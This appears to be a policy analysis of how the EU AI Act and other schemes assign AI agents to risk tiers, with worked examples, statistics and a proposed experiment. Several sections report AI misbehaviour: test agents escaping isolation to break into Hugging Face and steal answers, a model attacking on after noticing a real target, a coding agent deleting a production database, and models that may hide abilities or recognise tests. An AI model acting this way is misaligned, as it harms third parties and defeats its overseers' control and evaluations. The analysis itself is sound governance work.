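The Act may define safety components more broadly than the Commission does. In paragraph 184 of the draft, the Commission says that a system qualifies only if it performs one of six safety functions. The European Parliament and Council revised the Act's definition in July, after the draft came out. The revised definition includes components with a safety function, but also those "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people or property. The cost-cutting agent might meet the second part if an error it made could cut off a hospital's systems.

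The July law also partly supports the Commission's narrow reading. It explains that a system intended solely for automation, optimisation or user assistance does not have a safety function. But that explanation concerns the first part of the definition, and the final guidelines will still need to address what happens when such a system fails dangerously.

### Do paragraphs 12 and 77 fit together?

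Paragraph 77 seems to give providers more control than paragraph 12 does. In it, the European Commission equates a system's intended use with its purpose "as defined by the provider". If that purpose includes no use listed in Annex III, the system "cannot be classified as high-risk". Yet under paragraph 12, an agent's purpose may include hiring even if its provider has never mentioned it.

The paragraphs are compatible if paragraph 12 covers how to read a provider's documents and paragraph 77 covers what follows from that reading. A company that advertises an agent for any job people do at a computer has arguably defined a purpose that includes ranking applicants, since that is one of those jobs.

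Paragraph 12 applies especially where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", but paragraph 10 puts reasonably foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose. Whether ranking applicants is a use or a misuse depends on what the provider has written. It is a misuse if the provider has clearly excluded it everywhere, but a use if the provider has advertised the agent for everything. Capability therefore matters under paragraph 12 only if the provider has described the product too broadly.

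A provider could still challenge this reading in court. The Act defines intended purpose as a use "specified in the information supplied by the provider", and a provider that never mentions a use has arguably not specified it. The provider might add that the Council proposed a similar rule in 2022, before lawmakers settled on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. A court might reply that a provider advertising its system for "any job" has not been silent about hiring. I think this reply would be stronger against a company with very broad advertising than against one that merely forgot to exclude hiring.

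### What the examples contain

The draft's chapters on critical infrastructure and employment together contain 54 practical examples. Each separate item under a "practical examples" heading counts as one, even if it names several products. The count excludes illustrations in the explanatory text, such as four cybersecurity tools that the Commission places outside the high-risk class.

| Chapter | High-risk | Outside the listed use | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Total |
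|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 10 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| Employment | 14 | 11 | 7 | 32 |
| Both | 24 | 23 | 7 | 54 |

The European Commission does not call any of its 54 examples an agent, but two arguably meet the working definition. One searches social media, job boards and databases for candidates and draws up a shortlist, which makes it high-risk. The other uses calendars to arrange job interviews and sends reminders, and it is exempt. The robots that patrol heating plants might also count under a looser reading, although they follow predefined routes. None of these systems can run commands on a company's servers or spend its money.

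All 54 examples describe ordinary use. None involves someone using the system outside its stated purpose or turning it against its owner, the two criteria for misuse. This is expected, since under the law misuse cannot make a system high-risk. The lack of agents is harder to explain, because the Commission could have described an agent that handles recruitment from start to finish, which would clearly match Annex III.

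The examples closest to a cloud agent are probably the tools that manage support tickets, optimise networks or monitor them for attacks, all of which fall outside the high-risk class. An assessor who classified the agent by its resemblance to these tools would therefore not rate it high-risk, but neither would an assessor who ignored the examples and applied the Commission's rules. The examples may make the low placement feel more natural without causing it.

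Many of the employment examples work well as pairs. Software that an employment agency uses to rank candidates and suggest vacancies is high-risk, but software that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is not if it shows the results to nobody else. The comparison shows that it matters who controls the result. IMDA's pairs work similarly, but some vary an agent's permissions, which none of the Commission's pairs in these chapters does.

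The infrastructure examples are less consistent. One high-risk system detects anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns. Another detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, and the Commission says it lacks a direct safety function. A provider could truthfully describe the same product either way. The distinction is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 70, under which human involvement should not change the class.

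Some examples may be in the wrong class. The Commission classifies a real-time translation tool for transport staff as high-risk because it helps drivers and the control centre understand each other. It does not classify a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid as high-risk, although it acknowledges that the system's mistakes could affect grid stability. If the classes are meant to reflect how much harm a failure could do, the translation tool seems to be classified too high and the forecasting system too low. The July law's exclusion of user assistance might move the translation tool down, but it gives no obvious reason to move the forecasting system up.

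### A closed list and the reaction to it

The European Commission defends the closed list as a way to keep the rules "targeted and proportionate" and spare most AI systems unnecessary burdens. A provider can check a finite list to see whether its system is covered, whereas a general test such as "could this system cause serious harm?" might worry the maker of almost any agent. But a dangerous system with an unlisted purpose is not classed as high-risk, even if its danger is well understood.

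The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add, amend or remove uses through delegated acts, which do not require a new law. It can also change the exemptions. However, Article 7(1) confines new uses to the eight existing areas, as the 2021 proposal did.

Updating the examples is easier. The Commission plans to collect more from companies, national authorities and regulatory sandboxes, where providers can test systems under supervision. But because the list is closed, a new example can only explain a use already on it. For instance, an example could help readers by showing when an agent with cloud credentials becomes a safety component, but the credentials themselves would still not be a reason to classify the agent as high-risk.

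The Act has drawn public criticism from both directions. The following texts are not replies to the consultation and do not show which examples companies or campaigners want to change. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. If that is right, classifying a harmless system as high-risk is an expensive mistake, and a short list of examples is a sensible precaution.

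*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urge EU leaders to strengthen enforcement. The groups want the EU to be able to verify what AI companies report, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations. The letter concerns the most advanced models, but high-risk classification also begins with a provider's own assessment. Better checks would catch a provider that hid a hiring function, but they would not change the risk class of a cloud agent whose provider had described it accurately.

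The AI Act Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial groups, may advise on AI agents. Its members discussed agents as a possible subject on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk.

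## Whether agents are placed too low: incidents and measurement

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI agent with wide access to a company's servers will usually not be classed as high-risk. This matters more if such agents do serious harm that a higher tier would have helped to prevent. Several agents have done serious harm since 2025. ARC dates from July 2026, after most of these cases, but an assessor could have applied its questions to what people knew before the harm occurred.

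### Espionage with a coding assistant

Anthropic detected the Claude Code espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers broke into only a few of their roughly 30 targets. They deceived the agent about their purpose and left most of the work to it, making perhaps four to six important decisions themselves in each campaign. The agent sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret. Anthropic is the main source for these details, and Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) reports that outside experts had questions about its account.

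Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, and Liu and colleagues expect a coding agent that edits files with approval to fall in Tier 2. The attackers' deployment ran with little supervision on other organisations' systems, which is enough for Tier 3. An ordinary customer who chose Tier 2 was still right, and a more powerful worked example than autocomplete would have made no difference here. Anthropic stopped the campaign by investigating the activity and banning the accounts, which it could do whatever tier a customer had chosen.

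### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the backups were also deleted and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The main source is the founder's account. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the data was eventually recovered, and warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own explanation.

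TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an agent with production-level access, which means Tier 3 in ARC. But The Verge reports that the company had not realised the credential the agent found would allow the deletion. An assessor who also didn't know this would have described an agent confined to staging, and could in good faith have placed it in Tier 2.

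That mistake would have come from a missing fact about the agent's permissions. An example could have contributed if it led someone to picture a coding assistant as a tool that suggests code, so that they never thought to look for stray credentials. This is speculation, because none of these reports mentions a risk tier. A higher tier might not have prevented the damage, because the cloud provider let anyone with that credential, including an employee, destroy the database and its backups with one command.

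Under the EU's AI Act, the agent would probably fall in the residual minimal-risk level. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act only encourages voluntary measures at this level, such as codes of conduct.

### Hacking tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had left a test environment and broken into other organisations' systems. The agents were taking hacking tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so these incidents did not involve ordinary products in normal use.

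OpenAI tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, in what it considered a highly isolated environment (OpenAI, 2026). The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Meta has reported a similar problem in its testing.

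OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The oldest of the three models kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

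Suppose an assessor had trusted the isolation and scored Anthropic's test agents at 1 for reach, data sensitivity and the number of people affected. ARC would still have put them in Tier 3, because they worked without real-time oversight and one score of 3 is enough. Under the formula in *Recursive Governance*, which multiplies impact by autonomy, the same mistake can move an agent from the highest tier to the lowest. With the maximum scores for autonomy and tools, an agent gets 24 + 8 = 32 points if its impact is scored 8, which puts it in the highest tier, but only 3 + 8 = 11 points if its impact is scored 1, well inside the lowest tier.

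Anthropic concedes that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". Of all the incidents, this one comes closest to supporting the suspicion that narrow examples lead people to place agents too low, since the familiar idea of a harmless exercise may have made a dangerous setup look safe. But the error was about whether a network connection was open. Somebody could have checked that, and a more alarming example of a test range would not have revealed it.

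### Why incidents cannot give a rate

These cases show that agents can do serious harm, but not how often assessors place them too low, because an agent can fail even when its tier is correct and can run for years in the wrong tier without hurting anyone.

Collections of incidents have the same limitation, because they record harm. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, qualifies as an incident because the deletion directly harmed the company and its customers. Other coding agents presumably held similar credentials that day and did what their users wanted, but people don't file incident reports about those cases.

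The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic might not have looked for these incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed the one involving Hugging Face.

Anthropic's review is unusual in that it gives the total number of test runs. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If only some of the runs had a working internet connection, the rate among those that did was higher. Either rate describes break-ins during one company's hacking tests and cannot be converted into a rate of misplaced agents.

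### What ordinary use looks like

For ordinary agents, a denominator has to come from usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible.

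The 73% is an upper limit because Claude made these judgements and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. In the other direction, Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests, which would make agents look riskier than they are. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that most agents belong in a top tier.

Risk tiers, however, apply to agents rather than individual calls. If every agent makes 1,000 calls and 0.8% of all calls are irreversible, the share of agents that ever take an irreversible action could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those agents take only irreversible actions, to 100%, if every agent takes eight. Some irreversible actions are also minor, such as Anthropic's example of emailing a customer. And the analysis leaves out groups of actions that only a few customers perform, which may include some of the most dangerous.

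Supervision also varies within these averages. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in more than 40%. In ARC's terms, as a team gets used to its coding agent, its deployment can move from Tier 2 to one that might belong in Tier 3, even if the software stays the same. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they may be supervising it differently rather than less.

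A Claude Code turn, which runs until the agent stops or someone interrupts it, typically lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, passing the half-hour mark that Liu and colleagues use to describe autonomous coding agents. An assessor who judged the product by a typical session would miss these long turns.

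Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. Dividing the one espionage campaign by that number would not give a meaningful rate, because the sessions are a sample and the campaign began before the period they cover. These figures show that harmless use is common, which incident reports leave out, but they cannot show how many agents are in the wrong tier, because they don't include the tier anybody gave an agent.

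### Counting errors in both directions

To measure misplacement, researchers need to count misses (high-risk agents placed too low) separately from false alarms (harmless agents placed too high). For example, an invented organisation has 1,000 agents, of which 50 are truly high-risk, and must choose between two classification schemes. Both schemes can be compared with two simple baselines, each of which gives every agent the same label.

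| Approach | Misses (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy | Share of "high" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 20 | 95 | 88.5% | 24% |
| Scheme B | 5 | 380 | 61.5% | 11% |
| Label everything low | 50 | 0 | 95% | No "high" labels |
| Label everything high | 0 | 950 | 5% | 5% |

Labeling every agent low-risk gives the highest accuracy, even though it misses every dangerous agent. This happens because a miss and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount, and harmless agents far outnumber dangerous ones.

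A better comparison gives misses and false alarms different weights. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as r, the total is 20r + 95 for scheme A and 5r + 380 for scheme B. B has the lower total when r is above 19. Labelling everything low gives the lowest total when r is below about 3.2, and labelling everything high does when r is above 114.

The threshold of 19 is also the number of harmless agents for each high-risk one (950 ÷ 50). The two numbers match because B's miss rate is 30 percentage points lower than A's and its false-alarm rate is 30 points higher. With the same error rates but only 10 high-risk agents in 1,000, B would be better only if a miss were more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With 200 high-risk agents, it would only need to be more than 4 times as bad. Choosing between the schemes therefore requires some idea of how common high-risk agents are.

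The cost ratio r is also hard to estimate, because most misses do not end in disaster. Suppose an unnecessary review costs $2,000, and placing a dangerous agent too low adds a 2% chance of $1 million in damage. The expected cost of a miss is then $20,000, so r is 10 and scheme A is better. If the added chance is 5%, r is 25 and scheme B is better. Companies and outsiders may also disagree about r, because the company pays for the reviews while its customers may suffer much of the damage, as PocketOS's customers did.

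*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports how well an AI classifier assigned generated scenarios to the Act's risk levels. The classifier found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were correctly labelled. The 82% figure could be much lower in an organisation with few high-risk systems. For example, if half of the 1,000 agents in Scheme A were high-risk, 86% of its "high" labels would be correct instead of 24%, with the same error rates.

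### How well raters agree

Measuring errors requires correct answers, and people who classify AI systems often disagree about what those are. Researchers commonly measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. By convention, a value above 0.8 is satisfactory and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions.

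Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, asked 16 people who work with AI to sort eight cases into the risk levels of the draft AI Act. Four were systems that the draft considered, such as a spam filter. The other four had been difficult for earlier writers, such as a social robot for autistic children. Each person classified half of the cases with the legal text alone and half with a decision tree of questions.

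| Agreement (alpha) | Cases in the draft Act | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text alone | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| With the decision tree | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Agreement was poor throughout. The tree seems to have improved agreement on the cases that the law addressed and reduced it on the others, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a clear procedure will settle how to classify unfamiliar agents. But the difficult cases were chosen for their difficulty, and there were only four, so the result does not show that being named in the law makes a case easier.

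With the tree, the number of correct answers rose from 21 of 32 (65.6%) to 23 of 32 (71.9%). Hanif and colleagues scored only the cases in the draft because the others had no reference answer. Accuracy could well have been lower on the difficult cases, which an agent with cloud credentials would resemble more closely.

Nearly half of the raters mistakenly placed a system that recognises patients' emotions below the high-risk level, because they thought a system meant to help patients would do little harm to anyone's rights. A benign purpose can evidently lead raters to place a system too low even without a list of commercial examples.

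*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) is the closest existing study to an experiment on examples. Aiken randomly assigned 361 members of the American public to different classification frameworks. They made 1,831 classifications of real systems, from a credit scorer to a missile defence system. On average, people matched the experts' answer 51% of the time. They were better at judging a system's impact than its autonomy.

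Aiken found that people gave more consistent answers when a framework called its autonomy levels "action", "decision" and "perception" instead of "high", "medium" and "low". A summary table of the levels also helped. All the groups saw the same examples, so the study cannot show whether examples of narrow products lead people to place systems lower. However, people were reluctant to call any of the systems non-critical, even those the experts considered non-critical, which suggests that untrained readers may start from a rather high estimate of risk.

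### An experiment on examples

An experiment could test whether narrow examples lead raters to place agents too low. Raters would be randomly assigned to three groups, and all would read the same rules and assign the same agents to tiers. One group would see ordinary commercial examples, such as help-desk bots, autocomplete tools and hiring screeners. Another would see a mix of these and agents with wide permissions. The third would see no examples. The two sets of examples should be equally long and cover every tier, so that the first two groups differ only in the kind of product they see.

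The raters should be engineers, product managers and compliance staff, since they do this work in practice. They should be able to say that a description lacks the information they need. The agents' labels and permissions should vary independently. For example, only some coding assistants would hold production credentials, and an "autonomous security agent" might only be able to read public bulletins.

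| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The ordinary-example group misses more high-risk agents than both other groups | Narrow examples push dangerous agents down |
| The mixed-example group misses fewer, and the other two groups are equal | Narrow examples do no harm, but broader ones help |
| The mixed-example group misses fewer but raises more false alarms | Broader examples may make raters more cautious about everything |
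| The ordinary-example group makes fewer errors of both kinds than the group without examples | Ordinary examples help |

This would take around 210 people, which is realistic because Aiken recruited more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 30% at the 5% significance level, each group would have to make about 350 independent judgements of high-risk agents. But one person's judgements are not independent, since a rater who is cautious about one agent tends to be cautious about the others. If each rater judges ten high-risk agents and the correlation between those judgements is 0.1, each group needs 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 670, which would take about 70 raters. Each rater should judge a different ten agents from a larger pool, because results from only ten agents might not apply to agents in general.

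The experiment would need a larger share of high-risk agents than a real company has, or raters would see hardly any. Researchers could still use the error rates to estimate results for a company with few high-risk agents, as in the invented case. But raters who notice many high-risk agents may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the estimates would be rough.

### Who decides the right tier?

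The hardest part of this experiment is setting each agent's reference tier. The experts who set it should not see the examples that the raters receive, or the same bias could affect both groups. They also need more than the short description, because a lot can depend on a credential that the agent's owner has misunderstood, as happened at PocketOS. Somebody would have to list each agent's tools and permissions and, ideally, test the agent in a secure environment.

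The experts also have to know whether they are applying the AI Act or judging how much damage the agent could do. If they apply the Act correctly, they will classify a cloud agent with a purpose outside Annex III as not high-risk, and a rater who agrees with them is correct. If they judge potential damage, the same rating may be too low. An experiment that used only the legal answer could not detect agents that the law places too low. Researchers could collect both answers and report them separately.

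Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that classifying a system under the AI Act takes legal, technical and domain knowledge, so a panel needs people with different backgrounds. A mixed panel also makes agreement more meaningful, because five security engineers might all overlook the same legal problem. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into categories, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The paper cautions that agreement among people with the same professional profile shows that they are consistent, not that their interpretation is correct.

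*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) offers a workable model for combining the answers. It evaluates an AI tool that adapts the Act's requirements to a particular system. Five experts judge the tool's output, a majority requires at least three to agree, and the paper reports alpha with a margin of error. An AI model judges the same material without seeing the experts' answers, and its results are kept separate from theirs.

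A three-to-two majority is a weak reference, and Aiken found disagreement among experts as well. Reporting the results with and without the agents that divide the panel would be better than dropping those agents. Dropping them would make the results look cleaner, but it would also remove the unfamiliar agents for which examples may matter most.

### Auditing real placements

An experiment could show whether examples influence raters, but not how many real agents are in the wrong tier. To find that out, an auditor would have to independently reclassify agents that a company has already assigned to tiers. The low tiers need particular attention because nobody else is likely to check the agents there.

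A small random audit could easily make the low tier look safer than it is. Under scheme A, 875 of the 1,000 agents are in the low tier, and 20 of them are high-risk. An auditor who checked 100 of the 875 at random would find about two on average but have a 9% chance of finding none. Checking every low-tier agent that holds production credentials would probably find more with the same effort. The auditor would still need a random sample of the rest to estimate the overall miss rate, and should check some high-tier agents to count false alarms.

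## Classifying agents by capability and permissions

An auditor who checks every agent with production credentials is sorting agents by their permissions, regardless of the uses their providers advertise. An entire classification scheme could work this way. Researchers have proposed several schemes that describe agents by their properties, and some AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities before release.

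### Authority, autonomy and accountability

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, propose tracking an AI system along three dimensions before categorizing it, an approach they call dimensional governance. Decision authority is how far the system, rather than a human, makes the final decision. Process autonomy is how far it runs without human supervision. Accountability is how responsibility for the outcome is divided among the people and systems involved.

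Classifying agents by capability and permissions has been compared to classifying people by body mass index. Doctors calculate the index from height and weight, then apply cut-offs of 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity. If the medical evidence changes, they can move a cut-off and keep the same measurements. Similarly, a regulator could lower the level of agent authority at which strict duties begin without rewriting a list of products.

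In one of Engin and Hand's examples, a bank's algorithm flags possible fraud for a human to review. If the bank lets the same algorithm decline transactions, its authority rises and it needs stronger safeguards, although its purpose is still to stop fraud. Authority can also rise without anyone changing a setting. Software that advises doctors has little formal authority, but if doctors almost never override it, it is in effect making the decisions. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often doctors override it. A low rate is hard to interpret, though, because doctors will also rarely override software that is usually right.

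Engin and Hand want to keep risk tiers. For example, the EU's tiers could set the basic duties, and the three dimensions could adjust oversight within each tier. They also warn that changing the categories too often would leave organisations unsure of the rules.

The three dimensions describe who makes a decision and who is accountable for it, but not how much damage the decision can do. A calendar agent that moves meetings by itself and a cloud agent that deletes servers by itself could score the same on all three. Engin and Hand would let regulators set different limits for different fields of application. This would separate the two agents, but it would also make the classification depend on typical use again. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure a system's position on each dimension.

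### Agent profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, include an agent's effect on the world. They rate agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality, and call the four ratings together an agentic profile. They give four examples:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
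|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can only affect a game. A scheme that classified agents by autonomy alone would put them in the same class.

The efficacy rating combines the size of an agent's impact with the environment it works in. A minor impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if humans have to carry out the agent's suggestions, and 3 in the physical world. Each step above minor adds a point, and an agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment.

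A cloud agent doesn't fit this scale well. It can have real effects without a human carrying them out, such as deleting a database, but it doesn't handle physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same difficulty scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they describe as working mainly through humans but able to act more directly through software, and they gave it a 3. A robot vacuum cleaner would presumably also score 3, because its impact on the physical world is minor. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these scores rough guides and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

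Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match oversight to each dimension of an agent's profile rather than assigning the agent a single tier. An agent with an autonomy rating of 1 might need only periodic review, while one rated 4 might need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. This preserves more information than a tier, but an organisation deciding whether its board must approve an agent would still need some way to combine the ratings, such as the highest-dimension rule.

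The ratings are also judgements, and the available measures don't always capture what matters for risk. The Tool Dexterity Index, one of the measures Lassiter and Bent list, gives an agent 1 point for using a tool well, −1 for misusing it and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that always uses its calculator well scores 1, the maximum. A cloud agent that chooses the right command half the time and misuses its tools the other half scores 0 but is much more dangerous.

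### Separate ratings for capability and permission

A skilled employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who all work at the oil company ExxonMobil, apply this idea to AI agents there in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They give each agent one rating for what it can do and another for how much autonomy the company allows it.

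| Level | Capability (C) | Permitted autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns results when called | A human starts each small task |
| 2 | Helps humans make decisions | The agent only advises |
| 3 | Completes tasks that humans define, using tools | The agent acts under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Humans set goals and limits but don't approve each step |
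| 5 | Runs a whole operation | Humans set policies, and the agent decides within them |

A system's capability rating limits its autonomy, so a C4 system can have at most A4 autonomy. The company then considers whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, chooses a lower permitted level. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company uses. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate it C4 because it can break a request to find and fix gaps into steps, although each of its component agents is only C3. Rating the system as a whole avoids the problem of split predicates in device law, where companies combined features that looked safe individually. The company runs the system at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data.

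The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is C3, but the company allows it only A2, so it advises and humans act. A wrong choice of equipment could endanger workers and is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

These examples are narrow in that both come from one company's oil business, both run one level below their ceiling, and neither has A4 or A5 autonomy. They also illustrate the risk of mistakes rather than attacks. Zheng and colleagues say only that running one level below the ceiling is not always necessary, but a reader might conclude from the examples that it is always safe. Zheng and colleagues do explain what each system can do, what could go wrong and what would justify a different rating. With that information, a reader can check whether the same reasons apply to another agent, which would be much harder with only a name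 such as "coding assistant".

They justify A3 for the data system partly by saying that its repairs are reversible. But they also warn that a bad repair could silently reduce data quality, in which case no one would know to reverse it.

The capability levels depend more heavily on familiar products. Zheng and colleagues give "some AI coding tools" as an example of C3 and "advanced AI coding agents" as an example of C4. An assessor deciding whether a product is advanced could easily be swayed by its marketing. Zheng and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much ratings vary between applications.

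A C4 rating also does not identify the particular dangers an agent poses. An agent that plans marketing campaigns and one that plans attacks on computer networks could both be C4.

### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Some AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of particular dangerous abilities that call for stronger safeguards, and test each new model against them regardless of which products will use it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

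Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Another threshold covers models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI.

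The remaining threshold depends on permissions as well as capability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to sensitive assets to carry out serious sabotage. The same model could therefore meet this threshold inside a major AI company but not in a small shop.

Claude Opus 5.5 shows why it helps to ignore a model's typical use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes improvements in coding, computer use and professional work, none of which suggests a biological danger. An assessor who started from the label "coding model" would probably not have checked for one. Anthropic tested for it, and treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It added the same expanded biology safeguards that it uses for Claude Fable 5.

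Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still takes judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Thirty-two participants used the model to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

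Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have changed the answer, and doubts that this method will give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The export threshold for chips had the opposite problem, because everyone knew the number and Nvidia could design around it.

Anthropic also separates capability from permission in its own products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A test of the underlying model's abilities would give both the same rating, but they pose different risks.

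### One agent through two changes

Suppose a company has a coding assistant that runs on Claude Sonnet 5 and only suggests code. The company then gives the assistant a terminal and production credentials and lets it make changes under supervision. Some months later, the company replaces the model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and changes nothing else.

The company may switch models as routine maintenance, just to save money. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), the new model has the same list price as Sonnet 5 and costs up to 30% less per task. It also scores 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents on which Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%. Its cybersecurity abilities are comparable to those of the larger Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic gave a Sonnet model cyber safeguards of this kind for the first time.

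| Approach | Does it register the new tools? | Does it register the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | No, the purpose is still coding | No |
| ARC | Yes, authority and reach rise | Only if the agent's autonomy or scope also changes |
| Engin and Hand | Yes, the agent moves from advice to action | Only if people start to defer to it more |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Yes, efficacy rises | Probably, through goal complexity |
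| Zheng and colleagues | Yes, permitted autonomy rises from A2 to A3 | Yes, if its capability level rises |
| Company thresholds | Usually not, because the model is the same | Yes, the developer tests the new model |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles and Zheng and colleagues' paired ratings can reflect both changes, but neither would show that the new model is better at hacking in particular. Anthropic's tests would show that, but Anthropic does not know which credentials the company has given the agent. The company could get the model's test results from its developer and list the agent's permissions itself.

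Even this combination depends on somebody knowing the permissions. PocketOS did not realise what its agent could do with the credential it found, so a permissions list the company wrote beforehand would probably have omitted the danger.

### Missed abilities, false alarms and small firms

A capability test can miss an ability if the testers do not draw out the model's best performance. Anthropic's public log of policy changes (2026) includes a 2024 disclosure that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. By February 2026, it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its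 limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Small tests leave a lot of room for error even when the testers do everything right. Suppose 16 independent teams try a dangerous task with a model's help. If the model gives each team a 10% chance of success, all 16 will fail about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶), and the model may look safe.

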